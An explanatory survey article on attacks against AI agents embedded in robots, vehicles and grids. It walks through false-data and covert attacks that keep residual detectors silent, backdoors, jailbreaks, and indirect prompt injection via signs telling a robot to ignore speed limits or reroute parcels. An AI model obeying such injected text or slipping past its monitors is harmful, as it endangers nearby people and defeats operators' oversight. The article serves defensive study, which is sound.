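# Security Threats to AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems, and How They Differ from Classic Cyber and Physical Threats

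## Cyber-physical systems, embedded AI agents and the classic threat models

A cyber-physical system is a system in which computers sense and control a physical process. Power grids, water networks and transport systems are the standard examples, but robots, cars, drones and automated factories also count. Security works differently in these systems than in office computing, partly because there is less time for security checks. The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid protection relay that runs on a 4-millisecond cycle, which is too short for a check that takes seconds to run inside the loop. The other reason is that the damage from a collision, unlike a corrupted file, can't be repaired by restoring a backup.

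In the 2020s developers began embedding AI agents built on large language and multimodal models in cyber-physical systems. An embedded AI agent observes, chooses actions and causes physical effects, either directly or through other software. Attacks on such an agent can be as familiar as a stolen password or as new as a sentence on a sign in front of a robot's camera, which most security teams would not recognise as an attack. The first step in separating familiar attacks from new ones is to understand how the system normally works.

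### The control loop

A wheeled robot, for example, might carry bins between shelves and packing stations, in aisles where people also walk. Many times a second, it repeats four steps: it senses, estimates, decides and acts. Cameras, a laser scanner and wheel counters produce raw readings. Software merges these noisy readings into a single estimate of the robot's position and speed and the nearest person's location. A controller compares that estimate with the task and picks a speed and direction. Motors and brakes then turn the command into motion, which engineers call actuation. The motion changes what the sensors read next, so the steps form a loop.

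In the notation of control theory, the robot has a true state x(t) at time t (position, speed, load) and receives a command u(t). Physics determines the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The sensors deliver readings y(t) = h(x(t)) plus noise. The controller cannot observe the state x(t) directly, so it estimates it with a model that also predicts the sensor readings. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. If the wheel counters read 1.5 metres per second but the model, given the latest motor commands, predicts 1.0, the residual is 0.5 metres per second. The cause could be a slipping wheel, a failing counter or an attacker. An alarm on large residuals can catch all three, but control theorists have worked out when an attacker can keep the residual small.

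Delay matters as much as accuracy. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared stops in 0.75 metres, short of a person standing 0.9 metres ahead. If the brake command arrives 0.2 seconds late, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop and hits the person, even though the decision to brake was correct.

### Where an AI agent sits in the loop

This field was using the word "agent" before it adopted language models. *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) applies it to anything that perceives its environment and acts autonomously, without direct or continuous central supervision. A warehouse robot that follows hand-written rules fits this definition. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces how the way agents make decisions has changed. The systems of the 1980s and 1990s followed fixed rules,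 so they could do little, but engineers could predict their behavior. Later systems used machine learning only within single components, and were followed by learned policies that map sensor input directly to action. The most recent agents use large language and multimodal models for reasoning and planning.

The warehouse robot can use AI in four places. The least noticeable is perception, where a neural network trained on labelled images turns camera pixels into statements such as "person, two metres, left". Everything after that can remain ordinary control software.

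A language-model planner works in the decision step, at a slower pace. For example, a worker might ask a robot to clear the aisle by station four. The model breaks the request into steps or writes a short program, which a conventional controller then carries out.

A vision-language-action model, such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, handles more of the control loop. It is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It may produce no explicit plan for an engineer to check before the robot moves.

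The remaining place for an agent is outside the robot, where a supervising agent reads orders, maintenance logs and fleet data, and assigns work by calling software tools. Many such agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and using external tools and data sources. The supervisor doesn't control motors directly, but its tool calls can cause a robot to move. Hatami and colleagues note that trust can fail at every input, tool and other agent the supervisor relies on.

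Official guidance is cautious about how close AI should get to the machinery in industrial plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places AI uses on the Purdue model, a standard layering of industrial networks that runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, on tasks such as spotting a failing pump. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. CISA adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. The guidance mixes established uses with potential ones and counts no installations, so it is more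 useful as a guide to good practice than as evidence of how plants use AI today. The Purdue model does not fit robots and vehicles neatly, because the planner in these systems may be a single software call away from controlling the wheels.

### Threat models and attack surfaces

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what the defender trusts. *Analysis and Design of Actuation-Sensing-Communication Interconnection Structures towards Secured/Resilient Closed-loop Systems* (2015), for example, models an attacker who can disable some of the sensors, actuators and links between them. A simple controller computes its commands by multiplying the sensor readings by a table of numbers called the gain matrix. Each entry sets how strongly one sensor influences one actuator, so disabling the link between them sets that entry to zero. The designer looks for a matrix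 that keeps the system's essential properties whichever of the exposed entries the attacker removes. The model does not cover an attacker who sends false readings instead of cutting them off, so a controller that meets this requirement may still fail against that attacker.

The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence the system. For the warehouse robot, it includes the wireless link, the maintenance port, the fleet server's login page and the update service. It also includes the camera lens, the laser scanner and the markings on the floor.

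Classic cybersecurity concentrates on the first group. Attackers breach software, networks or credentials, and defenders try to guarantee the properties that Owoputi and Ray list: authentication (each party is who it claims to be), authorisation (each party is allowed to do what it asks), integrity (nobody has altered the message), availability and confidentiality. Classic physical security deals with attackers who tamper with equipment or jam it, for example by cutting a cable, blocking a scanner or drowning out a radio link. Defenders respond with locks, guards, spare equipment and mechanical stops.

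Researchers on cyber-physical systems combined the cyber and physical threat models well before language models arrived. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a theoretical paper from 2012, distinguishes deception attacks, which corrupt measurements or control messages, from denial of service, which takes away a resource, for example by jamming the channel. Both terms apply whether the attacker uses a computer or a radio transmitter. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) still treats these two, alongside eavesdropping, as the main categories of malicious attack. It separates all three from technical faults because attacks are deliberate. This difference matters for design because an attacker, unlike a worn bearing, can study the alarm threshold and deliberately stay below it.

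### Four classes of attack on the loop

Ma and colleagues give a more detailed division that follows the loop. They sort the classic attacks into four classes, each of which violates an assumption that control engineers had taken for granted. The warehouse examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What the designer assumed | In the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Readings reflect the physical state | Stray light makes the laser scanner report a clear aisle |
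| Control logic | The controller runs its intended logic, and disturbances stay within set bounds | Altered code raises the speed limit near people |
| Actuator | Commands to a motor or brake come from the legitimate controller | Another device on the robot's internal network releases the brakes |
| Timing | Clocks and delays are trustworthy | An old position estimate arrives with a fresh time stamp |

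GPS spoofing is a clear example of an attack through a sensor. A GPS receiver calculates its position and the time from satellite signals. The military signal is encrypted, but the civil one is public and predictable, so a transmitter can imitate it. According to Ma and colleagues' summary of the research, counterfeit signals can lead drones and vehicles far off course. The attacker needs no password and never touches the vehicle's software. Other sensors can also be deceived. Researchers have used sound to make the small gyroscopes in drones and phones report motion that did not happen, and have made laser scanners register obstacles that were not there. In all these cases, the navigation software worked correctly but received false data.

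Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is a control-logic attack and the most famous case in the field. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) concluded that its final goal was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. Its apparent target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fragile centrifuges spin at high speed. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on a removable drive.

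Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, divides the Stuxnet operation into three layers: the ordinary computers the malware spread through, the industrial controllers it manipulated, and the physical plant it was meant to damage. He found two different attacks in the code. The earlier and more complex one took over the controllers of the system that isolates failing centrifuges and relieves excess gas pressure. The malicious code controlled when the plant's own control program could run, and disconnected it from the real electrical inputs and outputs during an attack. Symantec found that this version also blocked operators' attempts to change the valves during an attack and replayed recordings of the plant's normal readings, so that operators saw nothing unusual. A residual alarm that received those recordings would have detected little.

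The later attack changed the speed of the rotors. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compared the commands in the code with what they knew of the machines. The code listed a nominal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which matches the Iranian centrifuge, and included commands to raise it to as much as 1,410 hertz. At that frequency the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, about the most its aluminium can withstand.

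Stuxnet's purpose is more certain than the damage it caused. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment the code searched for, and these centrifuges often failed anyway. Langner also leaves the outcome open. Whatever the damage, the code matters to the history of threat models because it shows that by 2010 somebody had built an attack that rewrote a machine's decisions and falsified its operators' view of them at the same time.

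An attacker who targets the actuators can bypass sensing and decision-making and send commands to them directly. In modern cars, dozens of small computers exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus, which Ma and colleagues describe as unprotected in the vehicles that researchers attacked. Koscher and colleagues showed on a complete car that anyone able to send messages on this network could engage or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker would need close physical access, and that the attack was therefore little more alarming than cutting a brake line.

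Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered that objection by taking partial control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), the weakness lay in the car's entertainment system, which accepted connections over a mobile phone network. The car's defences had relied on an assumption about who could reach the bus, and the phone connection made that assumption false. Valasek and Miller could disable the transmission. At low speed they could also stop the engine and engage or disable the brakes, but they could take over the steering only in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled roughly 1.4 million vehicles, according to PBS, and said it knew of no unlawful remote attack on any of its cars in the real world. The remedies came from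 the classic cyber model: close the exposed service, block the traffic in the phone network, and separate entertainment systems from brakes. The CERT Coordination Center also urged manufacturers to adopt threat models that include skilled, well-funded attackers and remote access.

Timing attacks look the strangest at first, because every measurement can be right while the system goes wrong. Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler, in *Going Up Against Time*, tested phasor measurement units, grid sensors that record where the alternating current stands in its cycle. Operators compare these angles between distant places, so the sensors need a common clock, and they take it from GPS. In a grid running at 60 cycles per second, a cycle of 360 degrees lasts one sixtieth of a second. A clock error Δt therefore shifts the reported angle by

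Δθ = 360° × 60 × Δt

A timing error of 26.5 microseconds produces a phase error of about 0.57 degrees, which alone reaches the 1 per cent total error that the industry standard allows. The error arises because the timestamp is false, even though the electrical measurement is unchanged.

The test used two sensors in the same room, one on true GPS time and the other on a clock receiving counterfeit signals, so any growing gap between them came from the spoofing. The spoofed clock pushed its sensor outside the standard in about eleven minutes, and the gap later exceeded 70 degrees. When the researchers ended the attack, the clock lost its satellite lock and showed an alarm on its front panel, but it kept sending time as if it were valid, and the sensor accepted it for about half an hour. *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks* (Shepard et al., 2012)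 likewise reports that a timing error of a few tens of microseconds is enough to violate the standard.

A false angle is more dangerous when an automatic controller acts on it than when it only appears on an engineer's screen. On one transmission link in Mexico, an automatic scheme disconnected hydroelectric generators whenever the angle between the two ends passed 10 degrees. In laboratory tests by Shepard and colleagues, a spoofed clock reached that offset about 250 seconds after the researchers took control of it. They infer that an attacker could make such a scheme disconnect a healthy generator, or hide a real fault by shifting the angle the other way. They tested only the sensors and projected from those results that a blackout could follow. A US Department of Homeland Security assessment, reported in E&E News's *GPS vulnerabilities could open grid to hacks*, found the electricity sector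 redundant enough to withstand most GPS disruptions, though spoofing several targets could cause significant outages. It expected the vulnerability to grow as grids came to rely more on these sensors.

### Attacks on trained models

Learned components are open to further kinds of attack, known from research on image recognition and chatbots. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model misreads it. An adversarial patch is a printed version. If someone sticks one to a box in the warehouse, the robot's vision network may fail to detect a person standing beside the box. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training. The model performs normally until a chosen trigger, perhaps a particular object on a shelf, comes into view.

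A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who jailbreaks a robot needs output that the machine can execute, not just offensive text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads as it works, such as a sign, a web page or a tool's reply, instead of making a request. The agent follows these instructions because language models have no strict barrier between the instructions they should follow and the text they should only read.

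Some of these threats closely resemble older ones. Owoputi and Ray, writing about agents in general, already listed "knowledge injection", in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's knowledge base to influence its decisions, and the logic bomb, which is triggered by an event such as a time or a place. A backdoor is similar to a logic bomb, but it is stored among millions or billions of learned numbers, so engineers cannot read it as they would a line of code. An adversarial patch resembles a sensor attack, except that the camera works correctly and records the patch accurately.

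The sign is harder to classify. Suppose someone tapes a notice to a shelf telling robots to ignore the speed limit, and the planner follows it. The camera image is accurate, the controller runs the software its engineers installed, the motors receive commands only from that controller, and the clocks are right. All the assumptions in the table hold in their usual sense, yet the robot is driving too fast near people. An old safety measure, a separate speed governor that the planner cannot override, would prevent this, but a password or an encrypted link would not.

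Specialists disagree about how much weight to give such cases and about which threats to embedded agents the classic models already cover. CISA treats AI risks such as prompt injection as additions to the traditional ones, and says access control and encryption still apply. Hatami and colleagues hold that agents and their tools create risks that the traditional cyber and physical models do not cover. Ma and colleagues go further, arguing that many failures come from coupling reasoning to a physical body, so neither language-model security nor cyber-physical security can explain them on its own.

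## What theory says about attacks on control loops and on agents

Control theory can settle part of this disagreement because it defines exactly which attacks an alarm on a control loop can detect. Most of the work concerns the residual, which is the difference between the measurements and the values a model predicts. An attacker who understands how engineers compute the residual can sometimes falsify the data without changing the residual.

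### False data that fit the model

The best-known result comes from power grids. A control centre estimates the state of a whole grid from many meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables (mostly voltage angles) and e is the measurement error. The matrix H has a row for each meter and a column for each unknown, and each entry gives the effect of that unknown on that meter's reading. Engineers derive H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, so the readings are partly redundant and a faulty one tends to be inconsistent with those from nearby meters.

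The control centre picks the state whose predicted readings lie closest to the actual ones:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to precise meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, and an alarm sounds if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms.

Suppose the warehouse robot's wheel counters and laser scanner each measure how far along an aisle the robot is, and both read 10 metres. The robot's position is the only unknown, so H is a column of two ones, and if the sensors are equally precise, the estimate is their average, 10. The alarm sounds when the length of the residual exceeds 1. If an attacker adds 2 to one sensor, the readings are 12 and 10 and the estimate moves to 11. Each reading is now 1 metre from the estimate, so the residual has length √2, or about 1.41, and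 the alarm sounds. If the attacker adds 2 to both sensors, the estimate is 12 and the residual is zero. A robot with orders to wait at the 10-metre mark would then back up to the 8-metre mark without triggering the alarm.

The general attack works the same way. The attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings and chooses a = Hc, which is exactly how the readings would change if the true state had shifted by c. The new estimate is

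(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix, which leaves c unchanged. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

So the estimate moves by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, while the residual does not change. In the robot example, c is 2 and a is (2, 2). Power engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that support each other, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all relied on the same residual test to detect errors.

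An attacker who controls only one of the robot's sensors can still exploit the alarm threshold's tolerance for small errors. Adding 1 metre to that sensor's reading moves the estimate by half a metre, to 10.5 metres, and produces a residual of about 0.71, which is below the threshold. Even this small error matters in an aisle with people in it.

The number of meters an attacker needs depends on how their measurements overlap. Liu and colleagues proved that an undetected attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. For the robot, m − n is 1, so controlling two sensors is enough. Large grids can be easier targets than this bound suggests, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby state variables. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker had to control 10 meters in most cases to insert a chosen error into one state variable.

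### What changes when the system is moving

The grid calculation uses one set of readings at a time, but a control loop can also compare readings over time. If the robot was at 10 metres a moment ago and its motors received no command, a sudden reading of 12 is suspicious even when both sensors agree. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* shows that monitors that use the system's dynamics can detect attacks much better than those that do not. Even these monitors cannot detect an attack if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation from some other starting state. Sending test signals through the system does not improve on a good passive monitor.

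The attacker can also add the 2 metres a few centimetres at a time, so that no single step looks surprising. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) examines how far an attacker who controls some of the sensors can push a system with feedback. The system uses a failure detector and a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a model's prediction with each new reading. The paper gives the exact condition under which the attacker can destabilise the system without setting off the detector. As summarised in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic), the physical process must be unstable, and the compromised sensors must register its unstable motion.

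An unstable process, such as a hovering drone, drifts further from its target unless something keeps correcting it. The attacker starts the drift with a nudge too small to notice and then subtracts the growing error from the sensor readings. Because the drift grows on its own, the attacker never needs to make a change large enough to trip the alarm.

Khazraei and Pajic found that some other estimators, which process readings in batches, can be vulnerable even when the physical process is stable. They also found that a classic cyber defence, checking the integrity of sensor messages, can limit the damage even when used sparingly. If the system makes this check at least once in every fixed interval, an attacker who wants to stay hidden can no longer make the error grow without limit.

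### Covert attacks

An attacker who can alter commands as well as readings can change what the plant does and hide the change from the controller. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes this method, which control theorists now call a covert attack. Suppose a command u produces the reading Pu, where P stands for the physics of the plant. The attacker adds a command v, so the plant's true output becomes Pu + Pv. The attacker then uses a model of the plant to calculate Pv and subtracts it from the reading, so the controller receives Pu, the same reading it would get without the attack.

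Smith simulated this on an irrigation system with two canals and two sluice gates. Fifty minutes into the simulation, the attacker lowered the water in one canal from 0.64 to 0.54 metres, while the controller's reading stayed at 0.64. When the controller later raised its target to 0.94 metres, the true level rose only to 0.84. The largest visible trace was a 3-centimetre disturbance in the reading from the other canal. It lasted ten minutes, and ordinary noise and changes in flow would have hidden it.

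These attacks require both access to the system and knowledge of how it behaves. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), which applies them to car steering, notes that the attacker needs simultaneous access to the sensor and actuator channels, and a better model when the sensors respond nonlinearly. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), Anand, Nguyen and colleagues describe covert attacks as provably undetectable, but only when the attacker knows the system completely, an assumption they call a useful worst case. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for someone who has only broken into the network, and looks for ways such an attacker could learn the system's behaviour unnoticed. Smith's attacker doesn't need complete knowledge, because a good model of the plant is enough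 even if the controller is unknown.

### Changing the goal

In this example, an attacker leaves the robot's sensors and motors alone but changes its goal from 10 metres to 15, where people are packing boxes. We assume the controller covers half of the remaining distance every second. The table shows the robot's position after one second, starting from 10 metres, and includes a more traditional attack for comparison.

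| Case | Command from the controller | Predicted position | Measured position | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal stays at 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal changes to 15 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Goal stays at 10, but an attacker adds 2.5 between controller and motors | 0 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

In both attacks the robot makes the same movement towards the same people, but the residual reveals only the tampered motor command. The reason is visible in the equations of a standard detector. If we ignore noise, the true state and the detector's estimate of it evolve as

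x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + K(y(t) − Cx̂(t))

where A describes how the state changes by itself, B the effect of commands, C how the state produces readings, and K how strongly the readings correct the estimate. Subtracting one line from the other gives the estimation error ε = x − x̂:

ε(t+1) = (A − KC)ε(t)

The command u(t) has cancelled out, leaving the residual Cε(t), so if the residual starts at zero, it stays at zero for every command the controller issues. A bad goal can affect the residual only through the command, so it does not change the residual. When someone tampers with the command after it leaves the controller, the true state receives an extra input that the detector does not account for, and the terms no longer cancel.

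In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012), the detector receives only the commands and the received measurements. This is a sensible design for finding faults and false data, but it tests only whether the data fit the physics, not whether the robot should have been sent to 15 metres. The cancellation is exact only while the model is accurate. If the floor sloped at 12 metres and the model assumed it was flat, an alarm might sound, but it would also sound for a legitimate trip.

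### How much of this is new?

A control engineer could fairly object that tampering with setpoints, the target values a controller tries to reach, is an old threat. Smith observed in 2011 that a covert attacker can in effect reset the setpoint to any value, and Stuxnet changed centrifuge speeds. The mathematics also needs very little extension, because theorists already write an attack as a false amount added to the readings or the commands, and they could add another to the goal.

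Attacks on control loops and on agents differ in what the attacker has to do first. Teixeira and colleagues compare attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, which data they can read, and which data they can alter or block. A covert attack requires a high level of all three. A replay attack, which hides current conditions behind old readings, requires no model of the plant, but the attacker must still record sensor readings and overwrite the current ones. Both attacks require someone to break into the system or tamper with its equipment.

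An attacker can give an agent a new goal through a spoken request, a notice on a shelf or a tool's output, without breaking into the system or having a model of the robot. The planner works out how to reach the goal and the controller drives the robot there smoothly, so the attacker doesn't need the engineering skill that Smith's attack required.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because older machines also took goals from their surroundings. Anyone with a roll of tape could redirect a line-following robot, and a convincing caller could persuade a human operator to change a setpoint. Tape can only change where a robot goes, whereas text can express any goal the planner can represent, including switching off a warning or ignoring a speed limit. The human operator is a closer comparison, because an agent that acts on text it finds is in some ways like a gullible operator, though it also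 has direct access to the motors.

The new part of the threat is therefore fairly narrow. The physical effect and the silent residual are both old, but attackers can now gain access much more easily, because the channel that brings the agent information about the world can also bring it orders. Even a fixed limit like the speed governor does not always help. A 12-metre limit would work if the robot should never go farther, but not if 15 metres is a normal destination when nobody is packing there. Ma and colleagues describe a related failure as "formally safe execution of unsafe intent", in which the control layer respects all its limits while carrying out a goal it should never have received.

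### Four claims about agents with bodies

Ma and colleagues base their case for a separate kind of failure on four claims, which they draw from a survey of other people's work and do not prove as theorems. All four describe real problems, but some have more to do with AI than others, and none requires an attacker.

**A sensible plan can be physically unsafe.** A robot may understand a request to pick up a glass quickly and correctly plan to reach for it, grip it and lift it, yet still drop it if there is too little friction. Suppose the glass weighs 0.3 kilograms, each of two fingers presses with 5 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.4. The grip can then hold 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4 newtons, which allows an upward acceleration of about 3.5 metres per second squared. The glass slips if the robot exceeds that acceleration. Ma and colleagues take this kind of case from SAFEL, a framework by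 Son and colleagues for diagnosing unsafe plans. They argue that language models learn words such as "push" and "lift" from text that rarely mentions contact points, forces or friction.

Older robots could drop glasses too, but their engineers normally chose the acceleration in advance and tested it on the actual object. A language-model planner can be given an untested combination of words and objects at any time. The claim therefore identifies a real change, although some of the evidence for its size comes from models of GPT-4's generation and could be out of date. An attacker can exploit this change with a request that sounds harmless, which a filter for harmful language would not block.

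**The same action has different results in different states.** Ma and colleagues write this as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

where s is the physical state and a is the action. Apart from the letters, this is the equation that control engineers have always used for any physical process. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking, for example, its stopping distance doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 metres. The brake command is the same, but the robot now hits the person standing 0.9 metres ahead.

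Ma and colleagues contrast this with digital systems, where they say identical inputs produce identical outputs. The contrast is overdrawn, since withdrawing 50 dollars twice from an account that holds 60 also gives two different results. The result of an action depends on the state for every robot, which is one reason engineers use feedback. This dependence rules out a fixed list of approved actions as a defence for agents, because approval would have to depend on the state too. It also gives attackers a second use for false data. If an attacker shifts the state estimate by c, the agent may choose an action that would be safe in the estimated state but carry it out in a different one.

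Errors keep growing in some control loops and stay bounded in others. Suppose a loop starts with no error, and each cycle multiplies the existing error by g and adds a fresh error of 1 centimetre. If g is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres. If g is 1.1, it reaches about 88 centimetres after 24 cycles. Designers of feedback controllers work hard to keep g below 1, so we can't assume that errors grow this way in robots generally.

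Ma and colleagues observe that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass on the uncertainty of their outputs. A vision network may output "the box is on the left" without indicating that its confidence is low, and the planner then treats this as fact instead of slowing down or looking again. Some newer systems are worse in this respect than older ones that use a Kalman filter. The filter calculates the uncertainty of each estimate, so an engineer can design the controller to be more cautious when uncertainty rises.

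Deliberate errors are also worse than random ones. Sensor noise pushes in different directions and partly averages out, but an attacker can push steadily in the direction the system amplifies. Mo and Sinopoli analysed this situation, and their result involves no AI.

**Steps that are safe one by one can add up to harm.** If the warehouse robot may place any bin under 15 kilograms on a shelf that can hold 100 kilograms, nine bins of 12 kilograms each pass the check but together overload the shelf. Ma and colleagues extend the point to layers of software. A language model chooses a goal, a planner finds an efficient path to it, and a controller follows the path. Each layer can do its job well and the result can still be dangerous, because information is lost between them. A worker might warn the robot about a ladder in the aisle, but if the planner receives only a destination, neither it nor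 the controller can take the warning into account.

Control theory offers a way to prevent a series of individually permitted actions from adding up to a harmful result. Engineers define a set of safe states and allow only actions that keep the system inside that set. If the robot starts inside the set, no sequence of allowed actions can take it out. The shelf in the example collapses because the check covered the weight of one bin and not the total load. Engineers can often list everything that matters for a machine with one narrow task, but nobody knows how to write the complete list for an agent that accepts open-ended requests in a building full of people. The problem is old, but the incomplete list makes it considerably harder to deal with in practice. An attacker can exploit it by dividing a forbidden task into permitted pieces.

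### Accidents and attacks

All four problems occur without an attacker, so evidence that a robot makes mistakes is not evidence that someone can make it misbehave on purpose. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a robot is safe from an attacker who can arrange the conditions for harm. Suppose a robot causes harm only when the floor is wet, its load is heavy and a person is in the aisle, and these conditions coincide by chance once in 10,000 trips. An accident investigator could reasonably call the robot reliable, but an attacker who can spill water and choose when to send the robot does not have to wait for the conditions to coincide by chance.

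Theory can identify such conditions, but not how often attackers will manage to create them. The result on false data assumes an attacker who knows H and can alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. A grid's configuration changes often with maintenance and faults, the current version is normally available only in well-guarded control centres, and many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids.

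Anand and colleagues use the number of components an attacker must compromise as a stand-in for likelihood, reasoning that attacks needing fewer components are easier. This helps a defender decide which weakness to fix first, but it does not give a rate of successful attacks.

When an attack tries to change the agent's goal, the uncertainty comes earlier, in whether the agent will accept the new goal. The equations predict that the residual will stay at zero once it has. But acceptance depends on how a particular model responds to a particular request or sign, which no known equation predicts. Researchers have to run many trials and count how often the agent accepts, and the result may change with the next version of the model.

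## How surveys classify the threats

Many research groups have now run such trials, and surveys sort their results into classes. A designer who knows an attack's class also knows which defences to try first, but the surveys disagree about the classes.

Suppose a delivery robot is taking a parcel to a customer's front door, but someone has put up a sign at the gate that sends all deliveries to a side entrance. The camera captures the sign clearly, the model reads it correctly, and the robot leaves the parcel at the side entrance, where a thief collects it. Another attacker might put stickers on a genuine sign so that the model misreads it. Both attacks could send the parcel to the same place, but they exploit different weaknesses.

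### Sorting by where the attack enters

Hatami and colleagues classify threats first by interaction surface, the kind of contact through which an attack reaches the agent. The user-agent surface covers people who give commands and receive feedback. The agent-agent surface covers plans, messages and tool outputs that agents pass to each other. The agent-environment surface covers what the agent senses or retrieves, and the outside tools it calls. They also classify threats by the attack's modality (fake video, synthetic audio, generated text, imitated behaviour or spoofed sensors) and by the attacker's capability, which ranges from opportunists with public tools to insiders and people who can compromise a supplier.

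The sign belongs on the agent-environment surface, as indirect prompt injection by an attacker with little capability. The fit is loose because the survey concentrates on AI-generated content, and none of its five modalities describes a handwritten sign. The same words on a digital billboard would resemble the projected road signs that the survey treats as visual deepfakes. The user-agent class also overlaps with indirect injection, because it includes injections that arrive through documents and tool outputs.

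These three axes form one step of SENTINEL, a method for choosing defences in six phases:

1. Describe the system: how fast it must react, what computing power it has, which outside parties it relies on and what a failure could cost.
2. Profile the threats along the three axes. Estimate each one's likelihood, impact, difficulty of detection and cost of mitigation, and rank them.
3. Discard defences that break a hard limit, such as the deadline of a control loop, and rank the rest.
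4. Combine the chosen defences in four tiers, which check inputs and their origin, detect attacks, respond to them and adapt to new ones.
5. Test the result in laboratories and simulated copies of the plant, then in pilots that start with less critical equipment.
6. Monitor the system, and revise the defences when detection gets worse, new attacks appear or the system changes.

The method puts the constraints before the defences, which should stop a designer from buying a detector that is too slow to use. Its output can be no better than the estimates in the second phase, and the designer would have to get those estimates for the sign from another source.

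Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, also sort by entry point, but more finely. They define an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can act directly on something the system relies on and make it untrustworthy. They distinguish twelve, from training data to the final execution of movements, and write an attack as

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

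where B₀ is the first boundary the attacker compromises, M the method, P the path through the rest of the system and E the effect. For the sign at the gate, B₀ is the "physical semantic environment", their name for meaningful content that the robot perceives correctly. M is indirect prompt injection, P runs through the planner to the action interface, and E is a parcel in the wrong place. For the stickers, B₀ is the sensors and M is an adversarial patch, while P and E can be much the same.

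This separation is useful because the two attacks need different defenses. More robust vision would help against the stickers, but it might make the sign attack more reliable by letting the robot read the sign from further away. To resist the sign, the robot needs a rule about which sources may change its destination.

Such a rule is hard to write because some text in the scene, such as a notice that a path is closed, should change the robot's route. Liu, Guo and colleagues would let text in the scene inform the robot but not override the goal set by its authorised user. That works for the closed path, since the destination stays the same. But a customer might also tape a genuine note to the door asking for parcels to go to a neighbour. Authority is the right problem to address, but the scheme gives the robot no way to tell who wrote the note.

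### Sorting by the part under attack

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and sorts attacks by the capability they affect. It arranges these capabilities in five nested layers: perception at the centre, then cognition, planning, action and interaction, and finally the agentic system, which adds lasting memory, tools and the ability to change itself. A door lock with face recognition has only perception. A museum guide robot that holds conversations adds cognition, a self-driving car adds planning, and a robot arm adds physical handling of objects.

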